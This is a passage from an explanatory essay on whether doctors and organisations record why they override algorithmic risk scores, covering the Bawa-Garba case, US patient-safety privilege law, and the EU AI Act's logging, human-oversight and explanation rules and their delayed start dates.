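A British case made this fear much stronger. In 2015, a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in Leicester, of manslaughter after the death of a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock. Many doctors came to believe that prosecutors had used her written reflections on her mistakes against her. The organisation that defended her said the jury never saw her training portfolio, but some doctors still became reluctant to write honestly about errors. The GMC has since said it won't ask for reflective notes when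 it investigates a doctor, although a court still can.

Some laws protect later discussion of an error but not the original record. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps material that hospitals prepare for recognised safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but it doesn't cover the patient's chart. A hospital could handle overrides the same way, keeping the decision record in the chart and the reviewer's grade in the protected system. Reviewers could then criticise a discharge freely, and the family's lawyer could still obtain Dr Lewis's entry.

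How much Dr Lewis should worry depends on what the entry would contain. The family's lawyer could quote the 15% forecast, but would find it harder to argue that Dr Lewis had overlooked the danger. A doctor who discharged a patient only to free a bed has more to fear from an honest entry, and is the most likely to write "steady on her feet" instead.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as credit-scoring systems, but it doesn't require people to record why they override a system.

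Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that those people can understand the systems' limits, watch for a tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard, override or reverse their recommendations.

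The Act comes closest to requiring a decision record in its rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most uses, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The log must identify both people, but neither has to explain why they accepted or rejected the match.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, hiring and parts of criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

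If a hospital's readmission score counted as high-risk under the EU AI Act, its log might show that the software produced an estimate of 30% at 10:40. The log wouldn't have to show that Dr Lewis read the estimate, sent the patient home or had a reason for doing so. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, including the main elements of the decision, but the right doesn't cover AI in medical devices. Where it applies, such as when a bank refuses someone a loan, the person has to ask for the explanation after the decision, so the bank could still compose its reasons then. A bank or hospital that wants reasons recorded at the time of the decision will have to require this itself.
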